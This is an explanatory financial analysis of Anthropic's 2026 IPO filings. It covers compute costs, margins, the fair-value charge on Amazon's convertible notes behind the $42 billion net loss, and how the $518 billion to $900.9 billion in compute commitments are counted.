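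Compute was the largest cost, but revenue growth offset most of its increase. From 2024 to 2025, compute costs rose by about $4.9 billion and revenue rose by $4.2 billion. The loss grew mainly because other costs rose almost sixfold, with nearly all of that rise in the second half of 2025.

Neither Dina nor Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, breaks down the other $5.32 billion. Salaries can only be a modest part of it. Huxiu reports revenue of $1.4 million per employee in September 2025, which implies about 2,000 employees. Assuming each cost $500,000 a year in salary and benefits, the total for the second half would be $0.5 billion. The fees cloud companies keep on marketplace sales would add about $0.3 billion at the hypothetical rate of 20%.

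A legal settlement was probably larger than either. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit brought by authors, and accounting rules would normally make that a 2025 cost. Together, the three items would account for about half of the $4.4 billion.

Much of the rest probably came from stock-based pay, the shares employees receive as part of their wages. This was probably no more than about $0.3 billion in the first half of 2025. But its cost depends on the shares' value, and investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion in September, according to Sacra. The same number of shares would have cost far more by the autumn.

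If this estimate is roughly right, the 2025 loss includes a large payment that Anthropic will not have to make every year, but stock-based pay recurs.

### Why the loss grew as compute fell relative to revenue

Compute and infrastructure cost 1,056% of revenue in 2023 and 160% in 2025, according to Huxiu. In 2024 the share was roughly 630%. The loss still grew because revenue rose faster than the loss per dollar of revenue fell. In 2023 these costs exceeded revenue by $9.56 per dollar of revenue, a shortfall of about $390 million on $41 million in revenue. In 2025 the shortfall was 60 cents per dollar, or $2.74 billion on $4.585 billion in revenue.

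Compute spending kept falling relative to revenue after that. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the public filing in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1* (Parekh, 2026). Huxiu reports 48% for the whole first half of 2026, but its own totals give 55%.

Anthropic also reports the inverse of this ratio, revenue divided by compute cost, and calls it "compute efficiency". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the figure as 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 two quarters later. A higher number can reflect better technology, higher prices or fuller use of chips Anthropic was already paying for.

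Fuller use of computing capacity probably matters a great deal. Anthropic typically orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), which compares the company to an airline that has to pay for its leased planes whether or not the seats are full. Much of the 2025 compute bill therefore followed from Anthropic's 2024 forecasts. When sales grow faster than expected, compute falls as a share of revenue even if the chips and models are no more efficient. The share would rise again if sales fell short.

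Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly and spreads the cost over time, which Strauss and O'Reilly liken to an oil company's investment in a new well. Compute expenses in later years will therefore not be fully comparable with the $7.33 billion for 2025.

### Training models and running them

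AI companies use compute mainly to train models and to run them. During training, chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The cost of training a given model does not depend on how many customers use it, but the cost of inference grows with every request.

The two invented companies below each spend $160 on compute per $100 of revenue, as Anthropic did in 2025.

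| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 |
| Inference | $60 | $120 |
| Training | $100 | $40 |
| Loss before other costs | $60 | $60 |
| Loss if sales double and training costs stay the same | $20 | $80 |

Company A keeps $40 from each $100 of sales, so it can become profitable by selling more. Company B loses $20 on each $100 of sales, so selling more increases its loss until it raises prices or finds a cheaper way to run its models.

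The $7.33 billion covers both serving customers and training models, and published accounts of the draft and the S-1 do not give separate amounts. Sacra notes that the compute figure includes spending beyond serving customers. Huxiu reports that Anthropic treats its chips as a single pool and uses its own software to assign work to whichever type offers the best value. The same chips can be used to serve customers at busy times and train models at quiet ones.

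Some uses of computing are also hard to classify, so two companies with identical costs could reasonably report different splits. Training often involves having a model generate large numbers of answers, which uses chips in much the same way as inference. Anthropic's engineers also use Claude to write most of the company's code, which is inference that no customer pays for.

### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue that remains after the direct costs of what a company sold:

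gross margin = (revenue − direct costs) ÷ revenue

For example, Sacra lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens that the model reads and $20 per million that it writes. A programming task in which it reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 brings in $6. If inference costs $2.40, a figure invented for this example, and there are no other direct costs, the gross margin is 60%, leaving $3.60 for training, salaries and other costs.

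The margin can vary widely between customers. Before the S-1 was public, PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026) suggested that it might be 15% to 25% for businesses that send very large numbers of requests, and over 60% for subscribers who use Claude lightly. A light user pays the full monthly fee but needs little compute. Anthropic's overall margin could therefore change just because its mix of customers changed.

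Rolfes also estimated overall gross margins of 29% for the first quarter of 2026 and 44% for the second, by subtracting compute costs from revenue. The same method gives minus 60% for 2025. It understates the margin by treating training as a direct cost of sales, but overstates it by leaving out cloud companies' fees and customer support. Sacra cautions that the ratio of revenue to compute "does not establish a gross margin".

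The totals do, however, limit how much inference for customers could have cost. In the second quarter of 2026, all of Anthropic's compute cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, so inference cost at most that much and left at least 52 cents for everything else. By then, revenue as a whole covered the compute used to serve customers, although some customers may still have used more than they paid for. In 2025, Anthropic spent more on compute than it earned in revenue, so the totals don't show whether revenue covered inference, and the company could have resembled either Company A or Company B.

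*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo's newsletter on the S-1, gives a much higher figure. An 85% margin leaves only 15 cents of each dollar of revenue for costs, and Anthropic had spent far more than that on compute in every quarter up to then. So the figure must leave out much of the company's compute or cover only part of its business.

Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to require more disclosure. They found that Anthropic's filing omits the number of tokens its models processed for customers and the revenue and cost per token. Oil and gas producers already have to report their output, average price and average production cost. Similar figures for tokens would show much more clearly whether Anthropic makes money on its sales.

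But tokens are less uniform than barrels of oil. Sacra lists Claude Fable 5.1 tokens at five times the price of Sonnet 5.5 tokens, so an average price or cost per token would shift whenever customers switched models. Separate figures for each model would solve this, but they would show competitors how far they could undercut Anthropic. Parekh already expects OpenAI to set its prices with the published figures in mind. A single gross margin would reveal less, and OpenAI's accounts already list the cost of revenue separately.

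### Adjusted operating income

Anthropic also reports adjusted operating income, a more favourable measure of its own. According to Nolan, this measure adds stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions back to the operating result. The contributions include company shares that Anthropic gives to match its employees' donations.

adjusted operating income = operating income + stock-based pay + non-cash charitable contributions

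In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million. Adding back about $2.31 billion gives an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion. The adjusted measure still includes salaries and all compute costs, including training. Like the operating result, it excludes charges on convertible notes.

The adjustment made less difference in the first half of 2025. Parekh gives an adjusted margin of minus 159% for that period, a loss of about $1.85 billion. The operating loss was $2.1 billion, so the two excluded costs came to about $0.25 billion.

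Before the S-1 was public, critics suspected that Anthropic's claims of profit depended on such exclusions. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, accused the company of feeding the press stories of profits based on accounting methods it would not define, and predicted that it would not make such claims in writing. Rolfes noted, more mildly, that a projected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026 counted training costs but not stock-based pay, so it might still have been a loss under standard accounting rules.

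Anthropic answered much of this in its public S-1, where it defined its adjusted measure and reported a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million after stock-based pay. Williams (2026) read the whole filing for *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* and was impressed, partly because of that profit. But one profitable quarter does not settle which costs investors should count.

### Whether stock-based pay is an ordinary cost

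Companies exclude stock-based pay mainly because it uses no cash. Its recorded cost can also rise with the share price, even if nobody works more or receives more shares. Cash is the better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable because its operations took in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. He also notes that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

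However, employees accept shares in place of wages, so Anthropic would probably have to pay more in cash to keep its staff if it stopped issuing them. Each new share also reduces existing shareholders' part of the company. Cash flow is an imperfect measure of the business too, because it includes interest. Anthropic earned $2.4 billion in interest in the first nine months of 2026, largely on money from investors, according to Strauss and O'Reilly.

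Stock-based pay belongs among Anthropic's ordinary costs because the company depends on it every quarter. Defenders of the adjusted measure can argue that deducting it counts it twice, since investors already allow for new shares when they divide the company's value by the total number of shares. That is a fair point about shares employees have already received, but it doesn't cover the shares Anthropic will have to issue in future years to keep paying them.

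Donation matching is harder to classify. The charge was about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and it depends on how much employees choose to give. But if matching is a lasting benefit of working at Anthropic, it is also partly a form of pay.

### Whether training is an ordinary cost

Adjusted operating income deducts the cost of training, though training is arguably an investment. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model in one year, and the model earns $2 billion after inference costs in the next. The model made a profit of $1 billion. But if the company spends $5 billion training a larger model in that second year, it reports a loss of $3 billion. Losses can therefore grow even when every model earns back its training cost.

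The main objection is that models do not last, because Anthropic's customers move to newer ones within months. A company that stopped training would soon lose customers to competitors. It makes sense to spread the cost of factories and power stations over many years because they earn money for decades. Even if a model's cost were spread over its useful life, most of it would fall within a year or so.

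Even a short delay matters at Anthropic's rate of growth, though. Its compute bill for the last quarter of 2025 was about $2.9 billion, which was 144% of that quarter's revenue but only 62% of revenue in the following quarter, when models trained in late 2025 could have been on sale. This comparison overstates the effect, because not all of that compute went to training, but it shows how much of the 2025 loss could reflect spending ahead of sales. If revenue stopped growing, a quarter's compute bill would be at least as large a share of the next quarter's revenue as of its own, and Anthropic would still have another model to train.

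## The $34 billion charge behind the $42 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss of $41.97 billion for 2025 consisted of an $8.06 billion operating loss and a $34.31 billion fair-value charge, partly offset by about $0.4 billion of other income. The charge arose because Anthropic had raised money through contracts that could convert into shares, and those shares became far more valuable as investors raised their valuations of the company. Under US accounting rules, the increase counted as a loss.

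### How a rising valuation becomes a loss

A lender who holds a convertible note can take shares instead of repayment, often at a price fixed in advance. Until the lender takes the shares, the company still owes the lender, so it lists the note as a liability.

Some companies carry such notes at fair value, which is roughly the price at which the obligation would change hands on the date of the accounts. The note is worth about as much as an ordinary loan when the shares are worth less than the agreed price, because the lender would rather be repaid. Once the shares are worth more than that, the lender would rather have them, so the note's value rises with theirs.

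The company then has a larger liability but no additional assets on its books. Investors may value it more highly because they expect big profits, but a company cannot record its own prospects as an asset. Its equity, which is assets minus liabilities, falls by the amount the note has gained, and the company reports that fall as a loss.

### A $5 billion note in numbers

Suppose a company is worth $60 billion and has 600 million shares, including those promised to a lender, so each share is worth $100. The lender has paid $5 billion for a note that converts at that price into 50 million shares. To keep the sums simple, the note pays no interest and is always worth the same as those shares.

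| | Company's value | Price per share | Value of the note | Result on the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $60 billion | $100 | $5.0 billion | |
| End of year 1 | $180 billion | $300 | $15.0 billion | $10.0 billion loss |
| End of year 2 | $350 billion | $583 | $29.2 billion | $14.2 billion loss |
| End of year 3 | $240 billion | $400 | $20.0 billion | $9.2 billion gain |

By the end of the second year, the company has reported losses of $24.2 billion on the note:

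total charge = 50 million shares × ($583 − $100) = $24.2 billion

The company received $5 billion at the start and has paid the lender nothing since. In the third year, investors become somewhat less enthusiastic, and the company reports a $9.2 billion gain.

If the lender instead converts at the end of the second year, the company replaces the $29.2 billion liability with $29.2 billion of new share capital, and the charges stop. The $24.2 billion of past losses stays on the books, so equity ends up $5 billion higher than before the loan. Equity would have risen by the same amount if the company had sold the lender 50 million shares on the first day.

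### The instruments and the accounting rules

Huxiu attributes the $34.31 billion to changes in the value of convertible notes, derivative liabilities and SAFEs. The US accounting rules for these instruments are in the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), which defines fair value in ASC 820.

- A company can choose to carry a whole convertible note at fair value under ASC 825. It cannot later reverse the choice for that note.
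- A derivative liability is an obligation whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a promise to sell an investor shares next year at today's price. ASC 815 generally requires fair value, and it can apply even when the promise is only one clause of a larger contract.
- A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, gives an investor shares at a later funding round in return for cash now. Unlike a note, it has no interest and no repayment date. Companies often have to treat SAFEs as liabilities under ASC 480, which covers promises to deliver shares worth a set amount.

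Many listed companies carry their convertible notes at about the amount they borrowed and report no loss on them when their share price rises. Anthropic carries its notes at fair value, probably because it chose the fair value option in ASC 825. Part of the $42 billion net loss may therefore come from a choice between two permitted accounting methods. How much is unclear, because under the other method Anthropic might have had to value some clauses of the notes separately as derivatives and record similar charges.

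### Amazon's notes

According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding on 30 September 2026. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic in instalments since 2023, and part of that had already converted into preferred shares (Fortune, 2026). Huxiu does not name the holders of the SAFEs.

Cape Fear Advisors found in the final prospectus that Amazon's remaining notes have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 a share. The notes convert into Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as nonvoting and held mainly by "strategic business partners", with otherwise much the same rights as the shares sold to the public.

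At the offering price of $83, the 1.84 billion shares were worth $152.8 billion, almost 25 times the principal. Most of that increase came in 2026. Amazon valued its notes at $42.2 billion in an April filing and at $146.2 billion on 30 September.

Anthropic valued the same notes on the same September day at $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. Anthropic's shares had no market price yet, so both companies had to estimate one. Anthropic's figure works out to $70.91 a share and Amazon's to $79.44. Cape Fear Advisors notes that some gap is normal, because the value of a debt depends partly on the borrower's own credit, but it could not explain one this large. If Anthropic had used Amazon's September figure, its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 would have been nearly $120 billion instead of $104 billion. A fair-value charge at a private company is therefore much less precise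 than its revenue.

### From operating loss to net loss

The table adds up the net loss for each period. The 2026 figures are unaudited, and those marked "about" come from subtraction or rounded totals.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $8.06 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Fair-value charge | $34.31 billion | $72.39 billion | about $21.9 billion | about $94.3 billion |
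| Other items | −$0.40 billion | $7.67 billion | about $0.8 billion | about $8.5 billion |
| Net loss | $41.97 billion | $80.75 billion | $23.29 billion | $104.04 billion |

The other items reduced the loss in 2025, probably because Anthropic earned interest on its cash. Huxiu's article also gives a 2025 net loss of about $44.4 billion, but that contradicts its own more exact figure and is too high to fit the table.

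Nolan called the net loss for the first half of 2026 one of the largest any company has ever recorded in six months. Commentators usually explain it by the charge on the notes, then turn to the much smaller operating loss. EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026), for example, takes this approach, following an analyst at the research firm PitchBook.

The fair-value charge explains most of the net loss, but not the other $7.67 billion. Without the charge, Anthropic would still have had a net loss of $8.4 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $7.7 billion for all of 2025 on the same basis. The remainder is also surprising because Anthropic earned $2.4 billion in interest over the first nine months of the year, so its other costs in that period must have come to almost $11 billion before the interest offset some of them.

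Published accounts of the filing do not explain these costs. They could include tax, interest on debt, or losses on new financing deals that gave investors terms worth more than they paid. The costs probably used little cash, since Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the same six months.

Sirois (2026), in *Everyone Sees Anthropic’s $104B Loss*, puts $22.3 billion of the third-quarter net loss "below the operating line", about $0.4 billion more than the charge on the notes. The difference may be tax, which companies usually deduct last. Adding the operating loss brings the net loss to $22.9 billion.

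Anthropic recorded a charge of $21.9 billion in the third quarter, although it sold no shares at a higher price in that period. Subtracting the charge from the notes' September value gives about $108.6 billion at the end of June, or $59 a share. Investors had paid almost the same price in the May and June funding round, $58.90 after adjusting for a later share split. By September, Anthropic's estimate of the notes' value was 20% higher, most likely because a stock market listing at a higher price was weeks away. In the S-1, Anthropic attributes the charges to "increases in our enterprise valuation".

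### The accumulated deficit

A company's accumulated deficit is the sum of all its losses since it began, minus any profits. Anthropic's was $52.2 billion at the end of 2025, $132.9 billion at the end of June 2026 and $156.2 billion at the end of September. Subtracting the 2025 net loss from the 2025 figure gives a deficit of about $10.2 billion at the end of 2024.

About $113.2 billion of the June total, or 85%, came from revaluing notes and similar instruments, according to Huxiu. The third-quarter charge raises that amount to about $135 billion. Anthropic's other losses since 2021 therefore add up to about $21 billion, including what it spent on compute and staff beyond its revenue.

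Revaluations before 2025 totaled about $6.5 billion. Most of that probably came in 2024, when the net loss was roughly $8.3 billion, $5.3 billion more than the operating loss. The gap between the two losses therefore existed before the draft prospectus, but it was small until the company's valuation rose sharply.

Anthropic's equity can also mislead readers, but in the opposite direction. It rose from minus $127.6 billion at the end of June to $7.6 billion three months later, Sirois reports. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in between, so profits cannot explain the rise. The most likely cause is a change in how it classified preferred shares. Under US rules, a company often has to exclude these shares from equity while their holders could demand cash in certain events, such as a takeover. If that right ends, the shares move into equity and the balance sheet looks much stronger, although the company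 has received no new money.

### What happened to the notes at the listing

Most of Amazon's convertible notes did not turn into shares at the offering, because a cap limits Amazon's stake to 12% and Amazon chose not to waive it. Notes for 293 million shares converted, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and notes for the other 1.55 billion became "rollover notes". Investors often expect charges like these to end when a company goes public, because convertible notes commonly convert then.

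More of these can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Until they convert, they remain liabilities that Anthropic has to revalue every quarter. Now that the company is listed, it can use a market price instead of an estimate.

Anthropic's result for the fourth quarter of 2026 will therefore depend heavily on its share price on 31 December. The table starts from the September value of $70.91 a share. It assumes that the notes that converted did so at $83 and that each rollover note is worth the same as the shares its holder can claim.

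| Share price on 31 December | Result on the notes for the quarter |
|---|---|
| $60 | $13.3 billion gain |
| $83 | $22.3 billion charge |
| $100 | $48.6 billion charge |

Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $1.55 billion to the charge. An $11 increase would create a paper loss about equal to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If the price fell to $60, Anthropic could report a net profit for the quarter even though its shareholders had lost money.

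The effect will shrink as Amazon converts more notes, though new ones may replace them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent for its chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt each quarter and would come to nearly $4 billion in the first year if Anthropic used the full amount. Huxiu describes these notes as convertible too. If Anthropic carries them at fair value, they could lead to more charges like the one it recorded in 2025.

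### Whether the charge means anything

Mowshowitz dismisses the first-half loss because it came from the stock going up and because the notes were "already de facto converted". Sirois, who owns Anthropic shares, also thinks investors should look past it. They have a good argument, because Anthropic promised Amazon a fixed number of shares, and that promise is no harder to keep at $83 a share than at $3.

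Mowshowitz is also close to right about conversion in economic terms. Amazon agreed to pay $3.37 a share, so the share price would have to fall 96% from $83 before its shares were worth less than that. Amazon's position is much like a shareholder's, even though most of the notes are still legally debt.

Cape Fear Advisors takes the charge more seriously, treating it as the other side of the investor's gain. Amazon paid $6.2 billion for a claim that was worth $152.8 billion at the listing. The difference would otherwise have belonged to Anthropic's other shareholders, including its founders and employees. Amazon excludes gains on the notes from its reported profit until it realises them, but its first-quarter 2026 profit included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investments.

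Whether the other shareholders lost anything depends on what Anthropic would have done instead. The table below shows ways the invented company from the earlier example could have raised its $5 billion, and the outcome of each once the company is worth $350 billion.

| Source of the $5 billion | Value left for the other owners | Losses reported |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary loan | $345.0 billion | none |
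| The convertible note | $320.8 billion | $24.2 billion |
| A sale of 50 million shares at $100 | $320.8 billion | none |

Compared with an ordinary loan, the note costs the other owners $24.2 billion, exactly the amount of the charge. In that sense the charge measures a real transfer. But a sale of shares would have cost them just as much, and the company would have reported no loss.

A share sale is the more realistic comparison for Anthropic. In 2023 it had $41 million in revenue, and few lenders would have given such a company billions of dollars at ordinary interest rates. Amazon risked losing its money and wanted a share of the gains in return. Anthropic also sold preferred shares to other investors at valuations that now look very low, and those sales passed value to the buyers without producing a charge. So the net loss includes only the part of this transfer made through notes and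 similar contracts.

The charge is therefore a poor measure of Anthropic's business, though it does reflect how much of the company Amazon can claim. Investors can better account for that claim in the share count. Cape Fear Advisors counts about 18.1 billion shares if Anthropic issues everything it has promised, including about 10% for the notes. An investor who divides the company's value by all 18.1 billion shares has already allowed for the notes, and would count them twice by also deducting the $130.5 billion liability.

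OpenAI's 2025 net loss of $60.4 billion was almost three times its operating loss, and Cape Fear Advisors attributes the gap to the same kind of revaluation. The difference between the two companies' net losses mostly reflects how each raised money and how fast its valuation rose.

### Common misreadings

Anthropic spent far less than $42 billion in 2025. Its operating costs that year were $12.65 billion, and some of those, such as stock-based pay, used no cash, like the $34 billion charge. By the middle of 2026, it had used only about $10 billion of all the money it had raised. Tully calls the first-half loss a "paper deficit" and calculates that Anthropic had $3.45 billion in free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on equipment and other long-lived assets) in those six months.

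Without the $34 billion charge, which was only on paper, Anthropic would still have lost about $7.7 billion in 2025.

Anthropic expects to settle the notes mainly in shares, so it does not necessarily have to pay Amazon the $34 billion, or the $130.5 billion at which it now carries the notes. But it must repay in cash any rollover notes that have not converted by their maturity date, so Amazon's ownership cap could still force it to pay part of the liability in cash.

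## What the $518 billion in compute commitments consists of

The $518 billion in the draft prospectus is the sum of Anthropic's contracts with six suppliers of computing power. Anthropic will have to pay most of it in cash. The payments run over about a decade and begin only as the suppliers make the capacity available.

Anthropic has to pay about 80% of the total even if it doesn't use the capacity. It could avoid much of the rest by ending one large contract early.

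### The six suppliers

The table uses the amounts and dates in the draft, as Reuters reported them on 29 September. The five-year term of the Broadcom leases comes from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), a later account of the public S-1. The yearly averages assume Anthropic pays each sum evenly over the contract.

| Supplier | Amount in the draft | Period | Average per year |
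|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | five years | $32 billion |
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $15 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | about $28 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $5 billion |
| AMD | more than $20 billion | | |
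| Total | about $518.2 billion | | |

Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $413.7 billion, or 79.8% of the total. Anthropic told investors that the same percentage of the total was either non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The other $104.5 billion is for SpaceX's xAI and the chipmaker AMD.

The firm minimum in the draft was closer to $414 billion, so the phrase "at least $518 billion" is not quite right. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts are minimums, but the xAI amount is the most Anthropic could spend, and the AMD amount is an expectation. If Anthropic left xAI early, it could spend less than $518 billion without breaking any contract.

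Broadcom's leases cost the most per year. Their total cost is about one and a half times that of the Amazon contract, but they last half as long, so they cost three times as much per year.

If the five contracts with known dates all ran at the same time, each at its average annual rate, Anthropic would pay about $91 billion a year, so the early claim that the whole $518 billion was due within a year was far off.

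Some of these deals were public before the leak. According to Augment, SpaceX had disclosed that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic had promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years. The public did not know how easily Anthropic could get out of these contracts.

### Take-or-pay commitments: Google, Amazon and Microsoft

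Under a take-or-pay commitment, the buyer pays an agreed minimum whether or not it uses what it has reserved. Suppliers want these terms because they have to build a data centre before they can earn anything from it.

In the draft, Anthropic committed to spending at least $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033 and to paying any shortfall. The minimum rose to $114.5 billion in the public S-1 and $121.3 billion in the first amendment, Rijo reported.

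shortfall payment = minimum − actual spending (or nothing, if spending is above the minimum)

The table applies this to the $121.3 billion minimum. It leaves out some adjustments and exceptions that Zinner mentions in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

| Compute Anthropic uses by July 2033 | Shortfall payment | Total paid | Cost per $1 of compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140.0 billion | none | $140.0 billion | $1.00 |
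| $121.3 billion | none | $121.3 billion | $1.00 |
| $90.0 billion | $31.3 billion | $121.3 billion | $1.35 |
| $60.0 billion | $61.3 billion | $121.3 billion | $2.02 |

Anthropic would be unlikely to leave half the capacity idle. While its spending is below the minimum, using more chips adds nothing to the bill, so Anthropic could use them to train larger models or sell Claude at lower prices. If demand were weak, it would probably do both before making a large shortfall payment.

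The table also assumes that Google compares spending with the minimum once, at the end of the contract. Yearly checks would be stricter. The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic used $10 billion of compute in one year and $23 billion in the next, it would meet the two-year minimum of $33 billion, but with yearly checks it would still owe $6.5 billion for the first year.

The $110 billion Amazon contract has similar terms. Anthropic can end either agreement only if the supplier breaks an important term and fails to fix it (an "uncured material breach"), not because Anthropic needs less compute than expected.

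The Microsoft contract has the same exit. Anthropic can also cancel individual instalments of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). This could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft has grown from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion.

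Earlier press reports put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business at $200 billion over five years. The filing gives a much lower minimum over a longer period, but Zinner cautions that the two figures may not cover the same agreements.

### Equipment leases: Broadcom

Under an equipment lease, a customer rents particular machines, such as chips, for a fixed period and has to keep paying for them even if better ones come out a year later. A cloud company sells computing as a service and decides which machines to buy and when to replace them.

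Neither side can cancel the $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases unless the other defaults. Forlini puts the rent on Anthropic's five-year leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Both figures probably describe the same leases, in which case the $36 billion difference is interest. With equal quarterly payments, that would be a rate of about 10% a year.

Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent, which could cover about a quarter of the $161.2 billion. Rijo found in the contracts attached to the S-1 that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". At 9%, compounded quarterly, $1 billion of postponed rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years.

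### Cancelable capacity: xAI

Cancelable capacity is computing power that a customer has reserved but can give up with notice. According to the draft, Anthropic could spend up to $84.5 billion with xAI through 2029 but could cancel most of it with 90 days' notice.

In the public S-1, the maximum had grown to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once xAI delivered all the capacity, in December 2026. It cannot cancel during the initial periods, which end in January or March 2027, depending on the agreement. After that, the 90-day notice period applies.

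If Anthropic gave notice as soon as each period ended, its last payments would cover June 2027. From October 2026 until then, it would pay the full rate for at most nine months, or about $28 billion, which is less than a quarter of the $120.5 billion.

But xAI can give the same notice, so Anthropic could lose this capacity before 2029. It would then have three months to replace computing power worth $37 billion a year.

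### Why later totals range from $542 billion to $900.9 billion

Several higher totals appeared in the six weeks after the leak. Anthropic signed new contracts during that time, but much of the difference comes from what each total includes.

Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion in contracts with an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for further computing on Google's TPU chips. Google and other suppliers would deliver this capacity between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic left the estimate out of its table of commitments because the cost depends on prices, how much capacity arrives and other conditions. Forlini's date of 31 December 2025 for the $417 billion cannot be right, because Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic then had $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases that had not started.

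Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts and found that Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion (70%) of it. Other figures from the same filing support his total. Herrera and Kahn reported at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, including deals with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out AI chips. The Broadcom leases bring that to $636 billion.

The draft lists $414 billion of the commitments as non-cancelable, or 80% of the total, compared with $441 billion, or 70%, in Tully's count. His percentage is lower because his total also includes the larger xAI deals and contracts with smaller suppliers, much of which Anthropic can cancel.

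The figure of "up to $750 billion" first appeared in accounts of the October draft, such as *Anthropic's IPO spotlight falls on its potential US$750 billion AI compute tab* (Li, 2026). Herrera and Kahn gave the same upper limit after the public filing. One way to reach that total is to add $475 billion in cloud purchases, $125 billion in chip leases excluding interest, and $150 billion, the top of the TPU estimate.

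Anthropic left the total for its commitments blank in the public S-1, but Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion. The filing lists $265.6 billion in purchase commitments and $321.4 billion in leases not yet started, both as of the end of June, plus about $245 billion in contracts added or amended since then. These add up to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures overlap, so a slightly lower figure is reasonable.

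On 2 November, Anthropic filled in the total it had left blank, giving it as $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, the most recent figure. Both figures cover purchase commitments and leases through 2045, including those signed after 30 September.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a narrower count from the same month, gives a much lower total of $671.5 billion in contracts for Anthropic, of which $441.7 billion is non-cancelable. It counts contracts for computing power at their maximum value and lists data centre leases separately, because adding the two together could count the same capacity twice.

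| Total | Published (2026) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | six suppliers, including the maximum for xAI |
| up to $750 billion | 21 October | an upper limit from a later draft |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion in contracts plus the TPU estimate |
| $630 billion | 27 October | seven cloud and equipment contracts |
| roughly $800 billion | 28 October | Mowshowitz's estimate from the public S-1 |
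| $895.4 billion | 2 November | all purchase commitments and leases through 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | the same, updated |
| $671.5 billion | 14 November | computing contracts at maximum value, without data centre leases |

Leases explain most of the gap between the draft's $518 billion and Anthropic's latest total of $900.9 billion. The latest total includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by 30 September, AIStockWire reports. Even if that includes all the Broadcom leases, $290 billion is for other leases, presumably mostly for data centres. The $518 billion did not include these other leases, though Anthropic had signed many of them before the leak. At the end of June, its leases that had not yet started already exceeded the Broadcom amount by $160 billion.

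The $518 billion also left out smaller suppliers. Nscale and Lambda account for about $85 billion of the cloud purchases that Herrera and Kahn counted. According to Cape Fear Advisors, another $11.6 billion is for Akamai, which disclosed the deal in its own filings but is not named in Anthropic's prospectus.

Anthropic's own totals probably include only a small part of the $84.5 billion for xAI. The $265.6 billion in purchase commitments at the end of June is just $13 billion more than the draft's minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. So the $518 billion and the $900.9 billion each include money that the other leaves out.

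The newer total is also not entirely firm, because Anthropic can terminate some of the leases and others depend on the landlord obtaining finance or permits. The clearest obligations, the three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases, come to $437 billion, or 49% of the total. But the $900.9 billion appears to exclude the TPU estimate, which would bring the total to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

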